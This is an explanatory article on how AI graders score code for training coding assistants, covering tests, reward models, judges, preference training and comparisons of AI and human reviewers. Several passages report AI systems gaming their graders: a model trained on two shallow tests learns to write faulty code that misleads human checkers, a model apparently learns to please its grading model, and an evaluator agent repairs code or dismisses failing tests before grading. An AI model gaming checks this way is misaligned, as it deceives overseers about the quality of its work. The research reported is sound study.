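# Using AI feedback to train coding assistants: grading correctness, security, maintainability and efficiency

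## How a grader's score changes a coding model

A coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that writes, explains and repairs software at a user's request. Developers train the model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, and much of this stage relies on scores. The coding model (the model learning to write code) produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader can be a set of tests, an analysis tool or another AI model. When an AI model supplies the score, ranking or written criticism, developers call it AI feedback.

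The score has to reflect several qualities. Correctness means that the program does what the task asks on every input it should handle. Security means that an attacker cannot use the program to steal data, run commands or do other damage. Maintainability is how easily programmers can understand and change the code later. Efficiency is how little time and memory the program needs. A program can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, points out that a program may meet every functional requirement and still have a security flaw, or behave correctly but be slow or hard to read.

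### From human feedback to AI feedback

The scores first came from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and outputs a number, which is high if a contractor would probably have liked the answer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to raise the score, called the reward. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

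AI feedback keeps this process but uses a language model in place of the contractors. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. A language model compared the answers, guided by a short written list of principles. The researchers wanted to scale supervision without adding people and to change the objective without collecting new labels. Both reasons apply to code, where a useful human label also takes a programmer's time. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires.

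### The graders

The default graders are executable tests, which run the program and check its output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, explains how the team produces these tests in bulk. A pipeline takes a change that a GitHub project has already accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The task enters the training set only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The tests then grade the coding model's own attempt as a pass or a fail. But tests need code that runs, with everything it depends on, and they check only the behaviour somebody wrote a test for. They can pass a faulty program (a false acceptance) or fail a good one (a false rejection), perhaps because they expect one particular function name.

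A static analyser searches source code for known fault patterns without running it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) used Bandit, an analyser that scans Python for security problems, to calculate one of the two terms in its reward, R = αR_func + βR_sec. R_func comes from running the code, R_sec comes from Bandit's findings, and α and β are their weights. Static analysers are fast and give the same result every time. But Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) note in *Themis* that these tools match predefined surface patterns, so they miss vulnerabilities that depend on other parts of the system or on run-time behaviour.

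Like InstructGPT's reward model, a reward model for code takes a task and an answer and outputs a number. This is called execution-free grading because nothing has to run. Paul and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on more than 350,000 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same task and a label for the better one. Many of the pairs come from the history of public projects. For example, if a programmer committed a change to close a security hole, the version after the change is labeled as more secure than the one before. A line in the prompt specifies which quality the reward model should score.

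A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words, from which a program extracts a score. It needs only instructions, though it can also be specially trained. A review by He and colleagues covers 42 studies of judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code, and divides judging into scoring one answer alone, comparing two, and ranking several. The instructions may include a reference solution or a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. A critic, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, writes out the faults it finds. A judge that answers with a whole number from 1 to 5 will produce many ties, and Paul and colleagues attribute part of the gap they found between judges and reward models to this low resolution.

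The newest graders are agents, which are judges that can use tools. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) compares a judge that sees one fixed excerpt of code with an agent that can take up to 100 steps through the repository, opening files and tracing which function calls which. That agent could not run the project's code, but the evaluator in *The Verification Horizon* can. It breaks the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and returns an overall score. Getting it to do this took several rewrites of its instructions. Early versions read the code but ran nothing, while others repaired the code before grading it or dismissed a failing test. The share of tasks on which the agent picked the best candidate rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with a fifth that had longer lists of prohibitions. The benchmark has only 104 tasks,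 so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### What training does with a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, divides the field into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. A grader's scores can be used in all three.

Developers can use a grader's score to filter example answers. A model writes many answers, the grader scores them, and they fine-tune the coding model on those above a threshold. Training ignores the scores after that, so an answer that barely passed counts as much as a perfect one. The Qwen Team tried this with whole software projects. An in-house model wrote them, and simple rules removed the broken runs, leaving 19,050 projects. The team then used the same model as the evaluator and kept the projects it scored at 8 or more.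 Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on 9,139 of these raised its benchmark score from 11.4 to 23.5. The same number of projects picked at random gave 21.6, and all 19,050 gave 24.8. Most of the gain therefore came from the data itself, and the grader's selection added about two points at equal size. At the first checkpoint, after 150 training steps, the random set was still slightly ahead.

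Preference pairs carry no scores, only the fact that answer A beat answer B. The usual way to recover scores from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a number s and ties the numbers to the chance of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to make the preference labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the label. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores that answer 1 point lower. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a 3 from one reward model may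 not mean the same as a 3 from another. This causes problems when developers combine scores. Paul and colleagues keep the scores centred near zero by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It uses the same formula but computes s from the coding model itself. Here s is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen earlier copy. Raising P then shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. DPO ignores how much better the preferred answer was, so it treats a pair that a judge rated 5 and 4 the same as a pair rated 5 and 1.

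Reinforcement learning scores answers that the coding model has only just written, so the feedback concerns its current mistakes. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Older methods train an extra network to estimate what score to expect on a task. GRPO takes several answers to the same task and compares each with the group. The result for each answer is its advantage, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out as

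advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the coding model writes four answers and the grader scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the deviations are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The squared deviations average 0.045, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.21. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the last less probable, while the middle two have no effect. A clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing any single token's probability.

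Because of this division, scores of 0.63, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 would have produced exactly the same advantages. GRPO therefore magnifies small differences within a group, including differences that are only noise in the grader. When all the scores are equal, the coding model learns nothing from the task. With pass/fail tests, this happens when all four answers pass or all four fail. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6.

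A grader that suits one use may serve another badly, as *The Verification Horizon* explains. When filtering a large pool, false acceptances do the harm, while false rejections only waste some good answers. With few candidates per task, false rejections do harm too. Reinforcement learning needs scores that put candidates in the right order and are spread widely enough, so an evaluator that marks everything low may be accurate and still stall training. The paper also compares language models as evaluators. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best candidate on 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%. Yet the projects that DeepSeek V4 Pro passed at the threshold of 8 did slightly better on the real tests, averaging 0.611 against 0.595 for those Qwen passed. The difference is small, but it shows that a better ranker need not be a better filter.

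### CodeUltraFeedback, an early complete case

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) ran the whole sequence from AI labels to a retrained coding model on hardware a student could afford. The models are long out of date, but every step is public.

CodeUltraFeedback contains 10,000 coding instructions, with 2,000 for each of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. The five do not include correctness or security. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction. GPT-3.5 then rated the four answers together, from 1 to 5, and gave a written reason for each rating. The highest- and lowest-rated answers became a preference pair. The study trained three versions of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta: one with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 100,000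 instructions with answers by GPT-4, one with DPO on 9,500 of the new pairs, and one with both in turn.

To measure the result, the team had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade each version's answers to 500 held-out instructions on a scale of 1 to 10, with GPT-4's answers as a reference. They also evaluated each version on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with tests.

| Version of CodeLlama-7B | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 | HumanEval+ solved at first try |
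|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| Both | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Training on AI feedback with DPO raised the fine-tuned model's score by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the grader, but by only 0.01 when GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5 had also labelled the training pairs. On the tests, DPO undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. The fully trained model still beat the original on all three measures, as Weyssow and colleagues say, and they credit the gain in correctness mostly to fine-tuning.

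The coding model probably learned to write the kind of answers GPT-3.5 rates highly. One result that supports this is that GPT-4 rated HumanEval+ solutions that passed the tests clearly higher than those that failed, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups almost the same. But on 100 answers that two of the researchers rated by hand, GPT-3.5 agreed with them more closely than GPT-4 did on most of the preferences, which is evidence against this explanation. They counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement, though, which is generous on a ten-point scale.

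Few developers would now let a general-purpose judge of that kind set the reward alone. Where tests exist, developers use them first and rely on a model's score only for finer distinctions. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the coding model make several attempts at a task, rewards them by the tests, and then adds small corrections from model scores. The corrections are capped so that every passing attempt still ranks above every failing one. AI graders now also check the tests themselves. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), agents write down what the task and the starting code require before they look at the hidden tests, so they can then find tasks whose tests check for something else.

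*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) identifies slow test runs as a bottleneck in training agents, and some work has no adequate tests. Reward models such as those of Paul and colleagues help in some of these cases. The Qwen Team grades web pages with an agent that clicks through them in a live browser, and whole projects with the evaluator described above. It also had human annotators mark stretches of real users' sessions as positive, neutral or negative. After training on those marks with a method related to DPO, the model solved 59.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

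## Whether AI graders judge code better than human raters

Models are cheaper and faster than human raters, which would be reason enough to use them, but some researchers argue that they also judge code better. They say that paid raters miss many faults and that models catch more of them. They also argue that checking code takes less effort than writing it, and that anyone can test a claim about a program by running it, which isn't possible with a claim about an essay. Their last premise is that people cannot review code as fast as models now write it. Each premise could be true or false independently of the others. For example, the volume of code could justify using AI graders even if they were worse than people.

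Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which a reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and comments on its faults. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding assistant. Grading for training is similar work, but they point out that a grader used in training can see extra information about the task and may be over-sensitive in a way programmers would not tolerate from a reviewer. Results from code review therefore carry over to training only roughly.

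### Paid raters miss many faults

In the best-known test of this premise, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To measure how many bugs a reviewer finds, the researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's Python answers and describe each as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, a function that should build *n* separate lists returns *n* references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. The contractors also tried each bug on an existing critic and looked for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

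Contractors from the same pool then reviewed altered answers they had not seen before. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time. Even so, they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

Raters also missed faults in ordinary training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly for tasks that did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures are not quite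 comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

Other programmers have the same difficulty. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by a language model correctly described short functions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and they felt equally confident about both. One typical incorrect assertion is for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion skips pairs with equal values when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself, so it raises an error on a correct result if the list's only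 close pair is two equal numbers.

Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate its reviewer's comments, but they still found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code. Even on Trębacz's own code, it sometimes took an hour's work to discover that a comment that had looked wrong was right.

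Training a model can make raters misjudge its code more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, on difficult algorithmic problems. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem, and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

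| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of faulty programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the programs were barely more often correct. The students put slightly more effort into checking, spending 558 seconds on each program instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. Faulty programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a student's tests while failing many of the hidden ones. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied more on testing than on reading.

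This is weaker evidence against human raters than it first appears, because no person approved anything during the programming runs. The reward came from two easy tests, chosen because their results correlated with human ratings almost as well as the raters' judgments correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). The experiment shows the effect of training on a shallow check, and an AI grader can be shallow too. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model solved more problems and its faulty programs misled people far less often.

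The results also depend on who the raters were. Nearly all of them judged unfamiliar code, and the students worked under time pressure. McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models they tested, and they describe their contractors as typical of those who produced ChatGPT's training data. That is the right comparison for deciding whom to hire as a rater, but it doesn't show how models compare with the best engineers.

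### Models catch more

In the 2024 experiment, CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper's bar chart of this comparison has no printed percentages, but another chart shows catch rates of very roughly 70% to 80% for the models. Contractors also compared critiques of the same answer without knowing who or what had written them. On inserted bugs, they preferred the model's critique more than 80% of the time. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

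Both sets of bugs skew the comparison. An earlier rater had already spotted every natural bug in the test, which favours human reviewers. The inserted bugs resembled most of CriticGPT's training data, which favours CriticGPT, although the contractors had tried to make them hard for a critic to catch. The preferences also came from the same pool of contractors whose judgement the experiment called into question, though these contractors had a description of the known bug, which made their task easier.

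McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to see. The shortage of comments suggests that effort explains part of the gap. CriticGPT highlighted about four problems per answer in its usual setting, and critiques with more claims caught more bugs. A developer could presumably close some of the gap by paying people to write longer reviews.

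Longer lists also contained more mistakes. CriticGPT reported trivial problems and nonexistent bugs much more often than the contractors did. Teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Other contractors preferred a team's critique to an unassisted person's about 60% of the time. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of this work, lists as one limitation that some raters mislabelled answers after reading about a nonexistent bug. The answers were also short, averaging about 400 tokens after the contractors altered them, and the critic never had to check more than one file.

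A critic's explanation can mislead the reader. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, adding plain-English explanations to assertions did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, but programmers who read them were more confident than those who had no explanation.

The best recent comparison is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. A pull request is a change that a programmer submits for others to review before they merge it into the shared code. Each one in the study contained a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only afterwards. AI agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. The researchers then checked whether each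 agent's top five comments included the bug, and Claude Opus 5 did best.

| Bugs | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 5 | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by people before the merge | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Found only after the merge | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| All | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

The size of the model's lead in the bottom row depends on how the researchers assembled the sample, in which human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. If the reviewers had caught three quarters of the bugs in the sample, they would have scored 75% and Claude Opus 5 about 76%. Yang and colleagues found caught and missed bugs in nearly equal numbers as they built the benchmark, but they note that the balance would differ in projects with stricter or looser review. In the upper rows, which are more informative, the best agent caught almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and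 missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

Human reviewers did relatively better on maintainability, while the agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems. The agents' scores fell by as much as 25.5% on two large codebases belonging to one company, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. But agents are improving quickly. In the same test on open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs. Within five months, Claude Opus 5 beat that by more than 24 percentage points.

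Other tests of bugs that passed human review give lower figures. Sashiko, an agent that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of 1,000 recent bugs of this kind when running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced reported bugs back to 584 pull requests that had introduced them. The strongest agents detected about a third, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. The tests cover different projects, models and ways of counting a detection, so the spread may not come from the agents alone, but it makes any single percentage a poor guide to how an agent will perform elsewhere. All of these tests measure the share of known bugs found, which an agent can raise by commenting more.

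Programmers' responses to review comments are a rough check on the comments' quality. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested. The agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so the projects adopted about 14,500 from each group. A programmer may ignore a correct suggestion, and Yang and colleagues observe that programmers sometimes accept a colleague's comment for social reasons. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the agents' suggestions were wrong or not worth making.

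### Checking code takes less effort than writing it

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it, because writing a correct change may require a long search through a project, while one failing input is enough to show that a change is wrong. They tested this by varying the computing budget of their reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, and measuring how many known issues it found in OpenAI's own code. An earlier version of the reviewer had raised these issues, and people had confirmed them. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens that the coding model had spent on writing the change, and extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

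The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known issues in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell more steeply as the budget shrank. This matters for training, where a grader reads mainly model-written code and developers want to keep the budget for each score small.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment includes only issues people had already identified, so it cannot show whether a new finding is correct. The selection is probably also biased towards easy cases. If an earlier version of the same reviewer could find a fault, its successor can be expected to find it with little effort, while a fault that takes days of investigation may never have entered the test.

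OpenAI also tracks what programmers do with the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But the reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. A fault that the reviewer overlooks for the same reason that the coding model introduced it draws no comment, so it doesn't affect these percentages. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which is a better sign, although the post gives no figures.

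The Qwen Team takes the opposite view in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily and that checking them reliably has become the harder task. One reason is that a request rarely states everything the developer wants, so a grader has to work out the intention before it can check the result. Another is that training widens the gap between what a grader measures and what the developer intended.

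The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. OpenAI measured how easily a reviewer can find a fault, while the Qwen Team is concerned with whether a grader can reliably recognize a good solution. A grader that accepts or rejects answers has to get both verdicts right, but a few successful runs can't prove a program correct the way one counterexample can prove it wrong.

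AI graders can also spend too little computation on checking. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors one correct and one faulty solution to a difficult programming problem and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Critiques from a model gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect this was because the coding model had made many attempts to find solutions to these problems, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, caught 36% of bugs at its lowest reasoning effort and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much.

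### Running the code can settle a dispute

McAleese and colleagues chose to study code partly because its faults are easier to confirm than those of open-ended conversation. If a critic flags a function as crashing on an empty list, anyone can run it on one to check. Developers can also learn how often a grader of code is wrong by comparing its verdicts with the results of good tests, which is much harder to do for a grader of essays.

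The benefit depends on having a specific claim to test. Contractors in the CriticGPT study often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program they judged, but after training they still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones because they had not thought of the inputs that would expose the fault.

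CriticGPT only read code, while the contractors it outperformed could run it. Even models that can run code do not always do so. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could run programs, but spent most of their steps reading and searching. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 6.9%. Some agents accepted a misleading comment or description without checking it. Running code does seem to help. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 explore the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, though they do not separate the effect of running code from that of seeing more of the repository.

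Some problems in a code change have no test to catch them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. An outdated or unnecessary instruction does not make a program crash. Three AI reviewers received the same changes that people had reviewed, along with the full repository. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of the 1,912 human concerns that experts judged valid, and the worst raised 1.3%. People often pointed out that something was missing, while the AI reviewers concentrated on formatting, broken references and consistency.

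Those percentages probably understate how well the AI reviewers did. An AI reviewer received credit only for raising a concern that a person had also raised, so valid new points earned nothing. Yang and colleagues criticise similar benchmarks for this. Instruction files are also an extreme case because, unlike most code, they can't be run. But the difference in what people and models noticed also matters for code, because a reviewer may need to ask whether a feature should exist or whether the author has solved the wrong problem. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code tried to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. More than 95% of AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect.

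### Human review cannot keep up

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this premise furthest, arguing that agents supersede human inspection because they can consider a file, its tests, its history and the project's documentation together, and can work at any hour without tiring. The objections above apply to its claims about quality, but its point about scale is hard to dispute. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as the CriticGPT contractors did on much shorter pieces of code, reviewing one day's pull requests would take about 83,000 hours, or a full working day for more than 10,000 people. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 took just under ten minutes per review, at an average cost of $2.97.

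Many projects already merge or close agents' work without visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular repositories. About 61% have no recorded review. Of the rest, agents alone reviewed 59%, and people alone reviewed 10%. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, and some changes may not deserve a review, so these figures do not establish that people were unable to keep up.

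Reinforcement learning produces too much code for people to read every attempt, but developers can use a smaller number of careful human judgements to check a grader or to train one. A reward model like InstructGPT's, for example, extends people's preferences to new answers. This only helps if the people can assess the code and don't defer to the model. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

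### Which premises hold, and for which raters

There is strong evidence that AI graders find more bugs than contractors and other raters who do not know the code. These raters miss many bugs. Models were already finding more in 2024 and have improved considerably since. A developer who uses a good current agent to grade correctness can expect it to catch more bugs than such raters would, though probably with more false alarms.

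A project's own reviewers are harder to replace. They miss many bugs, and the best agents catch a large share of those, including severe ones. But the reviewers also catch bugs that the agents miss, and they know what the project needs. The claim that models catch more is therefore reasonable for many functional bugs but doubtful for maintainability or anything that depends on unstated intentions. There is too little evidence to tell whether models catch more than the best engineers would with plenty of time.

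The remaining premises depend less on who the rater is. Finding a fault in a program is often easier than writing the program, but the evidence does not show that certifying a program as free of faults is also easier. Running the code helps both people and models if they choose inputs that expose faults. No kind of human rater could read every answer in a large training run, so developers need automated graders even for the qualities that people still judge better.

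## Correctness: what tests show and what a reading model adds

"Correct" can mean that a program passes the tests somebody wrote for it, that it meets the written requirement, or that it does what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that splits a restaurant bill. The requirement is to return each person's share in whole cents, with shares that add up to the total. The coding model writes:

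```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The double slash divides and drops any remainder. One test splits 900 cents among three people, another splits 1,000 cents among four, and the function passes both. But for 1,000 cents and three people it breaks its requirement, because it returns three shares of 333, which add up to only 999.

Adding the remainder to one person's share fixes this, because 334 + 333 + 333 = 1,000. The function then meets the written requirement, but it may not do what the user wanted. If twelve people split 1,007 cents, one pays 94 and the others pay 83 each, even though eleven could have paid 84 and one 83. The user never asked for shares that were as equal as possible, probably because it seemed obvious. A grader can only infer that preference from context, such as how the rest of the project handles leftover cents.

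### Why tests are the default reward, and where they fail

Running a test takes no judgement once somebody has written it. The same program normally gets the same result every time, and a persuasive explanation can't change it. For example, the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from issues that open-source Python projects have already resolved. Each problem has tests for the fix and tests that check that everything else still works. The coding model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests.

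Tests can check too little, like the two for the bill-splitting function, or they can be too strict. A test that requires the shares 334, 333 and 333 in that order would reject a function that returns 333, 333 and 334, although the user would be equally happy with either.

Overly strict tests are common even in carefully checked collections. Three experts screened each problem in SWE-bench Verified before it was included. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of these problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a valid solution that uses another name fails.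 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One original change fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not typical of the benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

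OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents that checked the tasks put the figure at 4.1%.

Training with an overly strict test makes a model less likely to give good answers that the test rejects. It can also reward the wrong ability, because the model can pass only by guessing or remembering a detail that the task description does not state. For example, the tests for one task in Django, a web framework, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release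 notes. Such tasks are a reason to check task quality before training, as the Qwen Team does.

Some code is also hard to run. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that every repository has its own language, framework and tools. Somebody has to build and maintain an environment for each one, without knowing in advance how much work that will take.

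A developer without tests can ask a model to write them, but a model that left out the remainder when it wrote `split_bill` may well leave it out again when it writes the tests. Agentless, a system for repairing code, has a model write tests that reproduce the reported bug and then picks the attempt that passes the most. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per problem, but only 65.0% when Agentless picked from 32 attempts. With the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, picking this way raised the score by one point.

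### How well models judge code by reading it

A model can also read the code and decide whether it is correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works, using pairs of answers to programming contest problems. Strong models answered each problem several times, and each pair contains one answer that passed the tests and one that failed. The judging model reads the problem and both answers, then picks the one it thinks is correct without running any code. Guessing would score 50%.

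The 5,352 pairs cover three tasks. In code generation, the judge compares two programs. In code repair, it reads a faulty program and its error message, then compares two fixes. In test generation, it compares two tests, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose expected output is correct. The benchmark evaluates 26 judges, five of which appear here.

| Judge | Reasons at length first | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
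|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did much better than the other judges. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically as a judge. Jiang and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better results to their checking their own work. Most judges were least accurate when assessing tests, which is another reason to be wary of model-written tests.

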